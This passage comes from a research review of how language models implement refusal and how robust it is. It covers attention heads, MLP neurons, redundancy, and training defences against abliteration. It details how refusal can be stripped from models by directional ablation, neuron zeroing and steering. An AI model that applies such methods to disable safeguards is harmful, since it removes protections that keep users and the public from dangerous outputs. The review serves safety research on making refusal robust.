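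These figures come from the more damaging of two methods, which keeps the head's output but makes the head draw equally on every earlier word instead of picking out the relevant ones. The other method shrinks the output almost to nothing, and it damaged refusal less in both models. Zhou and colleagues infer that safety heads mainly gather information from the request. But if refusal only needed that information, removing the output should do at least as much damage as making the head draw equally on every word. Part of the effect may therefore be spoofing, where the altered output makes later layers respond as if the request were ordinary. In that case, the 64% overstates how much Llama-2 depended on the head.

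*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found the signal in a small share of heads. It examined how three fine-tuned models refuse dangerous requests and questions they lack the knowledge to answer. Most heads contributed only weakly to the direction for either kind of refusal. However, the paper ranked heads only by what each one itself writes along the two directions, so the ranking can miss heads that matter a great deal but write little.

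### Gate heads and amplifier heads

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, searched for the components that make a model refuse once it recognizes a sensitive topic. Models that recognize the same topic as sensitive can respond to it differently. For a companion paper, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), Frank compared four models' Chinese-language responses to politically sensitive questions. A simple detector could tell from each model's activations whether a topic was sensitive, with at least 93.8% accuracy, but 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses contained propaganda, while 88% of GLM-4-9B's were accurate.

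Frank describes two kinds of attention head between recognition and refusal. A gate head reads the topic and writes a signal that triggers later heads. In Qwen3-8B, the gate attends mainly to the sensitive word in a political question, but to punctuation in a harmless question with otherwise the same wording. Amplifier heads come later, attend mostly to formatting and position markers, and strengthen the signal towards refusal.

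The experiments used pairs of prompts such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?" Frank ranked the heads of Qwen3-8B in three ways, and the gate was near the top in only two.

| Measure | What it captures | Rank of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | What the head itself adds to the refusal logits | 292nd of 1,152 heads |
| Directional ablation | The effect of weakening the head's output along a fixed direction | 6th |
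| Interchange | The effect of swapping the head's activation between paired prompts | 1st of 10 heads tested |

A head's direct contribution doesn't include its effect on other heads. For example, suppose a gate head writes 0.1 towards refusal, and three amplifier heads write 1.0 each when the gate is working and 0.8 each when it is missing. By direct contribution, an amplifier matters ten times as much as the gate. But removing an amplifier lowers the total by 1.0, while removing the gate lowers it by 0.7, because the gate's own 0.1 is lost and each amplifier writes 0.2 less.

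The ablation measure includes such indirect effects, but Frank weakened only the part of each head's output along one direction chosen beforehand, so a head that sends its signal along another direction will look less important than it is. On this measure, the head with the largest effect in Qwen3-8B was an amplifier, which accounted for 8.8% of the difference between sensitive and control prompts, compared with 1.8% for the gate.

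Interchange replaces the head's whole activation and tests necessity or sufficiency, depending on the direction of the swap. Frank classes heads that pass only the necessity test as amplifiers, because they strengthen a signal they cannot start themselves. The gate in Qwen3-8B passed both tests, with 1.13% for necessity and 0.34% for sufficiency.

These effects are tiny but unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 10,000 random reassignments of the data produced a result as strong. Frank tried interchange only on the ten heads with the largest ablation effects, so one of the other 1,142 could be a better candidate. The ablation and interchange rankings disagree less in other models. In each of Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, one head ranked first on both.

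The last two measures also may not measure refusal. Frank scored them by how little probability the model assigned to the control prompt's normal continuation after the sensitive prompt. An answer about the Berlin Wall is improbable after a question about Tiananmen Square whether or not the model censors the subject, so a head that only identifies the subject could pass both interchange tests. Qwen3-8B also refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts in the main set, 8 of them about Tiananmen Square.

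### What remains after the gate is gone

The gate does not appear to be the amplifiers' only trigger. When Frank set the gate's output to zero in Qwen3-8B, the direct contributions of five of the six later heads measured fell, but only by 5% to 26%. Three of five later heads weakened in Phi-4-mini, and two of three did in Gemma-2-2B.

The amplifiers must therefore receive most of their input from elsewhere. That input still depends on the topic, because Frank measured each contribution as the difference between the sensitive and the control prompt, which cancels out any constant output. It could come from other heads or from the MLP layers, which account for about 23% of the direct contribution to refusal in Qwen3-8B.

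This is evidence of partial redundancy, since the signal reaches the amplifiers by more than one route. It does not show whether the other routes could cause a refusal by themselves, or whether they were already active before the removal. Testing this would require removing the other routes, with and without the gate in place. The tested amplifiers each contribute less than 1% to the refusal logits in Qwen3-8B, so their losses are a small part of the total signal.

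Removing any head might weaken some later ones, so as a control, Frank compared the gate in Phi-4-mini with ten randomly chosen heads at similar depths, using 20 pairs of prompts for each. The comparison is coarse because an ordinary head would have the largest effect of the eleven about one time in eleven.

The models' generated text also suggests that no single head is essential. Phi-4-mini refused all 30 test prompts with or without its gate. Frank found that removing a group of heads in the gate's layer reduced refusals to 28, and removing 26 heads across several layers reduced them to 18. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the heads as a group reduced refusals only from 30 to 29. The drop to 18 in Phi-4-mini could mean either that many heads share the signal or that removing so many damaged the model generally.

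In a further test on Phi-4-mini, swapping ten heads across five layers had 3.31 times the effect of swapping the gate alone. Frank also found a group of heads that works against refusal, the strongest of which had a correlation of −0.86 with the gate across prompts. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Its researchers reduced the output of these heads to make the models safer, and list self-repair as one limitation of this approach. Whether a model refuses can thus depend on the balance between opposing heads, and removing one head that promotes refusal may not change the outcome.

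### The same search in twelve models

Frank extended the search to nine more models, for a total of twelve from six laboratories, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They include Qwen, Phi, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and GLM models. Using interchange, Frank found a head with some effect in each of the nine. Necessity ranged from 1.0% (Mistral-7B) to 4.7% (GLM-Z1-9B) of the difference between prompts.

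The abstract of *How Alignment Routes* in the programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes these results as the same gate-and-amplifier pattern in all twelve models. The evidence supports the more careful description in another version of the paper. Frank tested only three models to see whether removing the gate weakens later heads. For the other nine, he ranked heads by the sum of necessity and sufficiency, so a head could come first on necessity alone, which would make it an amplifier by his definition.

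The heads identified also depend on the prompts used. In a Llama model, the leading candidate changed to a head in a much later layer when Frank increased the number of prompt pairs from 16 to 120. In Qwen3-8B, the top three amplifiers stayed the same across three sets of prompts, but about half of the heads ranked 7th to 20th changed.

### Removing one head from larger models

Four pairs of models from the same generation allow a comparison by size. In the table, the ablation effect is the largest Frank found for any single head, measured in nats per token. A nat is a logarithmic unit for how improbable a text is. Interchange necessity is a percentage of the difference between the paired prompts.

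| Models compared | Largest ablation effect | Reduction | Interchange necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 and 0.129 | 8-fold | 8.4% and 1.9% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 and 0.105 | 1.3-fold | 1.1% and 3.2% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 and 0.083 | 17-fold | 3.4% and 1.3–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 and 0.016 | 58-fold | 2.4% and 1.3% |

The ablation effect is weaker in the larger model of every pair, but the size of the difference varies widely between pairs. The effect hardly changes from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, while interchange necessity almost triples. Model size cannot be the only influence, because the effect also differs widely between models of similar size. It is almost seven times as large in Qwen2.5-7B as in Qwen3-8B.

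The number of heads does not fully explain why the effects are weaker in larger models. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 heads and the 72B model has 5,120. If each head's contribution shrank in proportion, the effect would fall about 6.5-fold, much less than the 58-fold reduction. The same calculation predicts a 3.6-fold reduction for Qwen3, but Frank measured a 1.3-fold reduction.

The units also account for some of the difference. The ablation effects are absolute amounts, so they will be smaller in any model where the paired prompts differ less. Interchange necessity is a percentage of the difference between the paired prompts, and it falls by a little less than half in the Qwen2.5 pair. The two measures also involve different interventions, so neither can simply be used to correct the other.

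A small effect from removing one head does not show that a larger model is more redundant. If a thousand heads each supply a thousandth of the signal, losing one does little damage, but the model may have no other source of the signal if they all fail. Frank also did not compare models at equal levels of damage. Gupta and colleagues did so on the name task and found that the larger models repaired less of the damage.

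It is also unclear whether the candidates in the largest models are gates. They are deeper in the network than those in the smaller models, and the one in Qwen2.5-72B is in the last layer, so there are no later heads for it to trigger. Frank concludes that interchange remains informative in large models where ablating single heads does not. Interchange does seem to find heads that carry information about the topic, but it doesn't show whether those heads start a refusal.

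Frank is also the only author of both papers. Much of the work concerns censorship of Chinese political topics, which developers may build into a model differently from refusals of dangerous requests. It would help if another group repeated the size comparison with harmful requests and a measure based on what the models write.

### Strengthening and weakening the topic signal

Frank did look at written responses in a steering experiment, which strengthened or weakened the topic signal just before it reached the gate. As the signal weakened, Qwen3-8B's responses to questions about Tiananmen Square changed from refusals to evasive answers to factual ones. In Phi-4-mini, weakening the signal turned refusals of harmful requests into harmful guidance.

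The political result is based on a small sample. Frank tested 120 questions on 15 subjects, but the eight about Tiananmen Square were the only group that Qwen3-8B consistently refused without steering. Strengthening the signal raised refusals to 75% for questions about Xinjiang and about internal party politics. The model never refused questions about Hong Kong and gave slanted answers instead.

Three language models sorted the responses into categories. All three chose the same category for 76% of Qwen3-8B's responses, but for only 45% of the slanted answers. The boundaries between the intermediate stages are therefore uncertain, though refusals and factual answers were easier to identify.

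Steering at this point changes the input to every route that reads the signal, so the experiment measures the margin for refusal, not the number of routes.

### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

Experiments on heads may miss much of the mechanism, since MLP layers also write towards refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared attention and MLP layers in three models, using four measures of what they write. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and measure, the MLP layers wrote more towards refusal, mainly near the end of the network.

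Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, searched for individual MLP neurons. They measured refusal as the average logit of words that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average logit of words that open an answer, such as "Sure". To score each neuron, they multiplied two numbers:

I = c × Δa

c is how strongly the neuron raises or lowers the refusal measure, and Δa is how much its activation changes when a slight alteration makes the harm in a request harder for the model to recognise. A neuron gets a low score if it barely affects the opening words or does not react to the alteration.

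In Qwen3-4B, setting the top 50 of 350,208 neurons to zero lowered the refusal measure by 64% on the 16 prompts used in the search and by 57% on 200 new ones. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the measure by 0.2%. When Liu and colleagues copied the top 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into six harmless ones, the model refused all six.

Liu and colleagues work at Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In a post about the result, Unit 42 presented it as a warning. The group argues that refusal "lives in a thin template layer" rather than in a robust, distributed defence, and recommends external filters, which the company sells. It reports that removing the 50 neurons changed the format of 80% of responses to 520 harmful prompts.

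The paper reports that in 57% of those responses, the model replaced its standard refusal with a warning, for example that hacking is illegal and can have severe legal consequences. Only three responses counted as compliance, and all three included disclaimers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control the format of a refusal, not whether the model refuses. The post gives a different impression, but the model still declined in most cases.

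How often it survived is less certain. Another 18% of the responses were unclear, and some of these began to produce the requested text, such as an article called "The Climate Change Myth" when the prompt asked for climate denial. In a separate test on the 16 search prompts, Liu and colleagues counted 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance after they removed the top 50 neurons. This is hard to reconcile with 3 out of 520 unless the smaller test, which used short responses, counted warnings as compliance.

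The intact model's refusals often opened with "I'm unable to assist with that request" and went on to warn that the act was illegal and unethical. After the removal, the opening was gone but the warnings remained. This fits two pathways that were both active from the start, one for the standard opening and another for the warning, better than it fits a backup component that took over after the removal. The warnings remained even when Liu and colleagues removed 500 neurons.

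Liu and colleagues identified a separate set of neurons for each of four successive words of a refusal, then tested removing the sets individually and together. In Qwen, removing any one set produced compliance on at most 6 of 16 prompts, but removing all four produced it on 15, which looks like redundancy between the sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one particular set produced compliance on 14 prompts, but removing all four produced it on only 1, so removing more neurons can restore refusals. Both results depend on how the test defined compliance.

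Refusal is more concentrated in a few neurons in some models than in others. Removing 50 neurons lowered the refusal measure by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. The search may have missed the relevant neurons in Gemma-2-9B, because this model rescales each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Liu and colleagues found that their standard score can pick the wrong neurons in such models.

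Size made little difference among three larger Qwen models. The same number of neurons lowered the measure by 61% at 4 billion parameters, 57% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion. The measure fell by only 29% in a 2-billion-parameter model, so larger models are not always harder to affect. These models come from several generations, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how Qwen's developers trained them. Frank's single-head results therefore do not straightforwardly apply to groups of neurons.

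### Small sets that are sufficient

A small set of neurons can be enough to produce refusal even if the network has other ways to refuse, just as either input to an OR gate can turn it on without the other. To rule out redundancy, a researcher would have to show that the network can't refuse without those neurons, however few there are.

The 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B passed the sufficiency test on six prompts, but removing them seldom made the model comply on the 520-prompt test. They were sufficient but not necessary for refusal.

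In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) caused refusals by removing parts of the network instead of activating them, and found several small sets with similar effects. They worked with neuron rows, each containing the weights that produce one number in a layer's output. They used two established methods to estimate how much each row pushes the model towards answering harmful requests rather than harmless ones. One traces the output backwards layer by layer, and the other adds up the output's sensitivity to each row as the input changes gradually. They then set the highest-ranked rows to zero.

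In Llama-3.1-8B, rows from either method raised the refusal rate on hate and crime prompts to between 82% and 95%. The intact model refused 49% of the hate prompts. Refusals of the matching harmless prompts stayed at or below 8%. Yet across four models, only 3% to 6% of the rows in either method's top 1% were in both. These shared rows made up about 6% to 11% of each method's list, compared with 1% expected by chance.

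The result depends on which rows are removed. As a control, Eswar and colleagues removed the same number of random rows from each layer. Llama-3.1-8B then refused an average of 26% of crime prompts and 27% of hate prompts, compared with 93% and 81% when they removed the selected rows.

The edits also raised the refusal rate on a separate set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The hate and crime edits lowered scores on a test of mathematical word problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. Causing refusals of medical and legal prompts required removing up to 10% of the candidate rows, which largely destroyed the model's general abilities.

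Eswar and colleagues removed rows that support answering and found redundant ways to cause a refusal. They conclude that refusal lies in a redundant subspace, but their experiment does not test whether refusal would survive the loss of a channel that supports it.

Suppose a model answers a request only if a + b is at least 5, and two groups of rows supply a = 3 and b = 3. Removing either group lowers the sum to 3 and causes a refusal, so two lists with no rows in common can each cause a refusal when removed. Answering still isn't redundant in this model, because it needs both groups, as in an AND gate. The two groups might also act on the same later component, much as different steering vectors for refusal work through largely the same connections.

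Eswar and colleagues do not claim that their rows are necessary or the only ones that work. A test of redundancy would start with a model that already refuses, remove the rows that one method finds to support refusal, and check whether the rows found by the other method keep it refusing.

A third way of ranking rows, by average activation, gave nearly the same order with 8 text samples as with 128. But removing the top-ranked rows reduced refusals of hate prompts from 49% to 12%, so even a highly reproducible ranking can select the wrong components for the intended effect.

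## How training changes the redundancy of refusal

The models in the previous experiments differ in architecture, data and training, so comparing them cannot show how much training alone affects where refusal is located. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, came closer to isolating the effect of training by using three different methods to teach the same three base models to refuse. Other researchers have changed the training, hoping that refusal will survive the loss of a channel.

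### Three training objectives

Nguyen and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as assistants.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good responses to requests by raising the probability of each token in those responses. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (Ra-SFT) works the same way, but each response begins with a written explanation of why the request is safe or harmful.

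Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains a model on a good and a bad response to each request. It trains the model to imitate the good response and to increase the odds of that response relative to the bad one. A response with probability p has odds p/(1 − p), so a refusal with probability 0.8 has odds of 4, a harmful answer with probability 0.2 has odds of 0.25, and the ratio is 16. ORPO directly penalises harmful answers, whereas SFT only trains the model to imitate good responses.

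Nguyen and colleagues trained the SFT and Ra-SFT models on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO also needs rejected responses, so they built a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. Differences between ORPO and the other two methods may therefore come partly from the data.

### Where refusal ended up

To locate refusal, Nguyen and colleagues ran interchange tests on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They moved one component's harmless activation into the harmful run and measured how far the refusal score moved towards its harmless value:

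effect = (score after the swap − harmful score) / (harmless score − harmful score)

An effect of 1 means the swap removed the whole difference, and 0 means it removed none of it. A negative effect means the swap strengthened refusal, so the component had been suppressing refusal. The tests covered MLP layers and leading attention heads in the five layers that mattered most.

| | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
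|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One head (−0.33) | One MLP layer (+0.90) | Several MLP layers |
| Gemma | All components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) | Two MLP layers (−0.44 and +0.25) | All components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen | MLP layers that promote refusal | One MLP layer (−0.36) | MLP layers, the strongest at +0.48 |

MLP layers dominate in Qwen under all three objectives. In the ORPO version, the strongest attention head had an effect of only +0.19. In every version, the leading MLP layer stayed among the top five components in all 1,000 resamplings of the prompts.

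The dominant head in Llama after SFT has a negative effect on refusal, so removing it would make the model refuse more. Refusal does not depend on this head, and the head's dominance does not show how many components support refusal. The same head also has a negative effect after Ra-SFT (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15).

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training with reasoning produces a distinct kind of refusal in all three models. In support of this, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one from Ra-SFT. But the leading MLP layer after Ra-SFT promotes refusal in Llama and suppresses it in Gemma and Qwen, so the mechanism is not the same in all three. Part of the difference may come from measuring Gemma and Qwen at an earlier stage of the decision, because these versions write out their reasoning before they answer.

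The training objectives left the models vulnerable in different ways to attempts to bypass refusal, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the location of refusal caused these differences.

### Whether even effects mean redundancy

Nguyen and colleagues describe the even pattern in Gemma as redundant encoding, but swapping one component at a time cannot establish this. If each of the ten components tested has an effect of at least 0.24, the effects add up to at least 2.4, while replacing every activation in the network gives an effect of exactly 1. Overlapping effects like these are typical of components that depend on one another, so they suggest dependence rather than redundancy. For example, if three components pass a single signal along in sequence, swapping any of them stops it. Each has an effect of 1 and the effects add up to 3, even though the network has no redundancy. Swapping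 several of Gemma's components together would help to distinguish redundancy from dependence.

The Gemma results are also noisy. Across two runs under matched conditions, the same ORPO model switched from refusing to complying on 18 of the 256 harmless prompts.

### The proposed trilemma

Nguyen and colleagues also claim that none of the three objectives achieves everything one would want from safety training. They list three goals:

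- Refusal should not be concentrated in a few components.
- Steering a model towards safety should preserve its general capability.
- Small, local edits should be able to correct its safety behaviour.

The first and third goals conflict almost by definition. If refusal is spread so widely that no single component matters much, editing one component cannot change it much. To test local correction, Nguyen and colleagues steered a single attention head in three of the nine trained models. Steering the head in Gemma had little effect, as expected if refusal is spread out in that model.

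In Llama, the single-head method failed for a different reason. The model sometimes just repeated the question, even when the steering strength was zero. Steering at zero strength should leave the model unchanged, so the method was probably disturbing the network in some other way. This result is therefore poor evidence about whether the model can be corrected.

Steering whole layers worked better. Nguyen and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. After ORPO, Gemma refused 31.6% of them. Steering it away from refusal lowered the rate to 20.4%, while harmful answers rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. Its score on a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed at 45%. This model comes close to meeting all three goals if editing whole layers counts as local and if its refusal really is distributed.

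The evidence for a conflict with capability is stronger in the other two models. Steering the SFT version of Llama towards refusal lowered its MMLU score from 35.5% to zero. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, so the model had stopped answering properly. In the SFT version of Qwen, the most effective steering cut harmful answers from 32.8% to 5.6% but also cut the MMLU score from 59% to 30%.

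Nguyen and colleagues also apply the criteria inconsistently. They fault ORPO for over-refusal, but SFT caused more of it in every model, with rates of 59.6% in Llama and 62.4% in Qwen. They fault Ra-SFT for making responses longer and more expensive, but neither length nor expense is among the three goals. All the steering results come from single runs. The trilemma reasonably describes some of these models, but the experiments do not show that a training method must give up one goal to reach the others.

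### Refusal in the first few tokens

Efforts to make refusal more robust build on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which studied mainly Llama-2 and Gemma models. It found that safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens of a response. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so once a response has begun with "I can't", a refusal is the likely continuation. Training can therefore produce refusals by changing only the opening, but a model that has begun to comply is then unlikely to stop.

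One remedy is to train on recovery examples, in which a response starts to comply and then turns into a refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested this on five models but found that it also made three of them refuse many more XSTest questions. The share answered fell from 98% to 26% in Llama-3-8B, from 98% to 40% in Gemma-2-2B and from 72% to 30% in Llama-2-7B, but it did not fall in Gemma-2-9B or Qwen2.5-14B.

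*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of an unsafe response at each position. Its staged training raised the average suppression across three models from 3.3 to 9.0 between positions 20 and 100, so the effect of training lasts further into the response.

A model that can begin refusing at many positions in its output has redundancy across positions. Refusal at all of those positions may still depend on one internal direction, in which case ablating that direction at every position would disable it everywhere. The same model can therefore appear redundant in tests across output tokens but not in tests across internal channels.

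The signal for harm does not necessarily fade during a long response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a response and read the activations there. These activations separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the response had gone, and much more clearly than the activations at ordinary generated tokens. A model can therefore still represent the harm in a response it fails to refuse. Recovery training may connect that signal to refusal rather than add a second copy of it.

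### Dropping attention heads during training

Earlier experiments left open whether dropout had encouraged the backup heads in GPT-2 small to form. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately used dropout to spread refusal across more attention heads. They further trained four chat models that already refuse (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen2-7B), each on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions.

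During this training, Huang and colleagues gave each attention head a 50% chance of being switched off and doubled the outputs of the remaining heads to keep the average total output the same. The model could then refuse reliably only if many different subsets of heads were each enough to produce a refusal. They also trained the model on harmless instructions with every head active, to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

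Before the extra training, removing 50 of Llama-3's 1,024 heads was enough to make it answer harmful requests it had refused. In all four models, the rate of harmful answers rose much more slowly after the training as Huang and colleagues removed heads. They plot this comparison but don't tabulate the values.

The side effects were small. MMLU scores fell by about one percentage point in three models and stayed the same in Qwen2. On a set of harmless requests chosen to provoke refusals, the refusal rate rose by two points in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three.

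These results are promising, but they do not establish how much redundancy the training added. Huang and colleagues compare the new models with the originals. Comparing them with a model given the same extra refusal training without dropout would show how much of the improvement comes from dropout.

The method for choosing which heads to remove is another problem. It ranked heads by how much each wrote along the refusal direction, ignoring the sign, so a head that suppresses refusal could rank as highly as one that supports it. The ranking also misses gate heads. If the extra training changed which heads matter without changing where they write, the same ranking could pick the wrong heads and make refusal look more distributed than it is.

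Damage to a model can also be mistaken for safety. As Huang and colleagues removed more heads from the original Qwen, the share of replies in which it said it was not sure what the user meant rose from 0% with 50 heads removed to 46% with 200. A classifier that checks only for harmful content would count these replies as safe.

Dropout could make refusal redundant across attention heads without making it redundant across directions. Suppose a model refuses when its heads' outputs along one direction sum to at least 3.

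| | Before dropout training | After dropout training |
|---|---|---|
| Written by three heads | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Largest head removed | 2, complies | 4, refuses |
| Whole direction removed | 0, complies | 0, complies |

### Longer refusals

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) tried to protect refusal from directional ablation by changing how refusals are written. (Abliteration is directional ablation made permanent by editing a model's weights.) The paper suggests that standard refusals have a compact internal signature because they are short and similar. The refusals in its training data instead give a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. Of the 10,000 training examples, 5,711 are ordinary instructions with helpful responses.

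The paper then ablated a refusal direction in each of three retrained models.

| Model | Refusal score before and after | MMLU before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100 and 92.7 | 46.4 and 41.8 | 16.7 and 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100 and 90.9 | 65.0 and 64.5 | 23.7 and 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 and 96.7 | 59.6 and 54.4 | 26.7 and 49.5 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. The ablation, not the training, caused these changes in perplexity. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, perplexity almost doubled although refusal hardly changed, so the removed direction was important for something other than refusal.

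The models' responses now begin with an overview of the topic. Activations at the end of the request, where researchers usually estimate the refusal direction, may therefore reflect the coming overview more than the refusal that follows it. Refusal could still depend on one direction that becomes active a few sentences later. Researchers could test this by estimating a direction just before the explicit refusal and ablating it. If the model still refused, a dispersed signal would be a more convincing explanation.

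### What training under ablation rewards

A more direct approach is to remove the refusal direction during training and reward the model for refusing anyway. DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), removes it at randomly chosen layers and token positions. In the paper's experiments, updating the direction as the model changed gave unstable estimates that often failed to control refusal, so the method uses a single direction computed before training.

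This training rewards a model for refusing when the old direction is absent. The model can learn to do this in several ways. Suppose the original signal lies along a direction p, and after training the model can also use a direction q perpendicular to p.

| Direction removed | Signal moved from p to q | Parallel pathways along p and q | q is a backup for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
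| p | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| q | Complies | Refuses | Refuses |
| p and q | Complies | Complies | Complies |

A test that removes only p cannot distinguish these models. The model in the first column is no more redundant than it was at the start, but its single channel is now somewhere the original probe does not measure.

To distinguish them, a researcher has to search the trained model again and remove what the search finds. But if the model has parallel pathways, the new search may return a mixture of p and q. Removing that mixture could erase both signals, as the diagonal direction did in the earlier two-entry example, and make a redundant model look like one with a single channel. The researcher should therefore subtract the part of the new direction that lies along p and remove only the remainder. If refusal stops, the signal has moved, but if it continues, the model may have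 parallel pathways or a backup. Removing both directions together then shows whether there is another route.

The last row depends on finding every route. If q is hard to detect, for example because no single direction captures it, refusal will survive all of these removals. That result would show that the search had failed, but not how many channels remained.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) deliberately moves the refusal signal. The method replaces activations that produce refusal with random substitutes, called aliases, and edits later parts of the network to process them correctly. The computation stays roughly the same, so the method hides an existing channel without adding another. After ablation, refusal scores for Llama-3-8B were 2.16 points higher than in the unprotected model, with a loss of less than half a point on MMLU. The gain for Gemma-2-9B was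 14.70 points, with a larger loss in capability.

### Removing every earlier direction

Coalson and Hong designed their training to create new pathways instead of hardening one. Their method has three steps, repeated up to ten times:

1. Search the current model for a direction that controls refusal, and add it to a list.
2. Remove every direction on the list from the activations at all layers and positions.
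3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while all of them are missing, and to answer harmless requests as the original model did.

If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the listed directions, the removal in the second step is

h' = h − QQᵀh

This extends directional ablation from one direction to several. Because the model cannot use any direction found earlier, it has to refuse in some other way.

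As a comparison, Coalson and Hong trained a version of Llama-3-8B with only the newest direction removed in each round. They then removed all ten directions from both models. Harmful answers rose from 0% to 97% in the comparison model, but only from 0% to 1% in the model trained with every earlier direction missing. Removing one direction at a time during training therefore gave the comparison model several directions that control refusal, but it rarely refused when all of them were removed.

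With the full method, the model still refused after all ten directions were removed, which is impressive. Something outside those directions must have produced the refusals, so the result can't show that the ten serve as backups for one another. The model was also trained to refuse under this kind of removal, so the test measures how well it learned that task more than how well it would refuse after an unfamiliar kind of removal.

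Other measurements suggest that some of the earlier channels remain. In the finished model, five of the ten directions were two to three times as active on harmful requests as on harmless ones. When Coalson and Hong added the directions one at a time, three of them each made the model answer fewer than 10% of harmless requests. These results, together with the unknown route that remains after removal, are the best evidence so far that training can create parallel pathways for refusal.

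To confirm that refusal is redundant, one would have to disable the unknown route and check that the known directions are enough, which nobody can do until they find that route. The last five directions were almost inactive, and Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have encoded refusal nonlinearly, in a way their search cannot detect. The different directions might also feed into the same later components, as different steering vectors for refusal do, which would still leave the model with a single point of failure.

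The full method usually caused less over-refusal than DeepRefusal. The table gives the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that each model answered.

| Model | Original | DeepRefusal | Every earlier direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72% | 60% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 34% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 62% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 72% | 96% |

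These percentages are based on only 50 questions. Coalson and Hong included 200 other XSTest questions in their training data, which probably helped their method. Their method lowered average accuracy on six general tests by less than one percentage point in every model.

### Searching again in the trained models

In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these training methods by estimating a new refusal direction in each trained model. They argue that training under ablation protects a model only against ablation of the direction used in training, and that ablating a newly estimated direction will usually work. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B support this for one method and partly contradict it for another.

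The harm score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a model complied with harmful requests after its refusal had been attacked. The attack in one column uses the difference between average activations, and the attack in the other uses an automated search over many ways of removing refusal. ReFAT and ART both train a model to refuse without its original refusal direction.

| Training | Harm, difference of averages | Harm, automated search | Coherent responses |
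|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 99% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 98% |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.05 | 54% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100% |

ReFAT gave almost no protection against erasing a new estimate of the refusal direction. The training may have moved the refusal signal to a new direction, or it may never have changed the model much. The new estimate may also have mixed two pathways, so that erasing it removed both. The result also depends on how well Brugere and colleagues reproduced ReFAT. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its published results.

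ART did much better against the new estimate, which contradicts the general claim that such training is tied to one direction. But harm rose to 0.60 under the automated search, so the model still had a vulnerability that the simpler estimate had mostly missed. Someone who used only the difference of averages would have overestimated how redundant the model's refusal was.

The low scores for refusal aliases are misleading because only about half of that model's responses were coherent. Brugere and colleagues found the same problem elsewhere. For example, one general safety method reduced harm in a small Llama model to 0.003, but the model also refused 86% of harmless requests.

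Their own method, INSEP, tries to make the refusal direction hard to estimate in the first place. It measures how well a direction separates harmful from harmless requests:

d = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

Suppose the activations along a direction average 4 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. Then d = 16/2 = 8. If training lowers the harmful average to 1, d falls to 0.5 and the groups largely overlap. INSEP lowers d while training the model to keep refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

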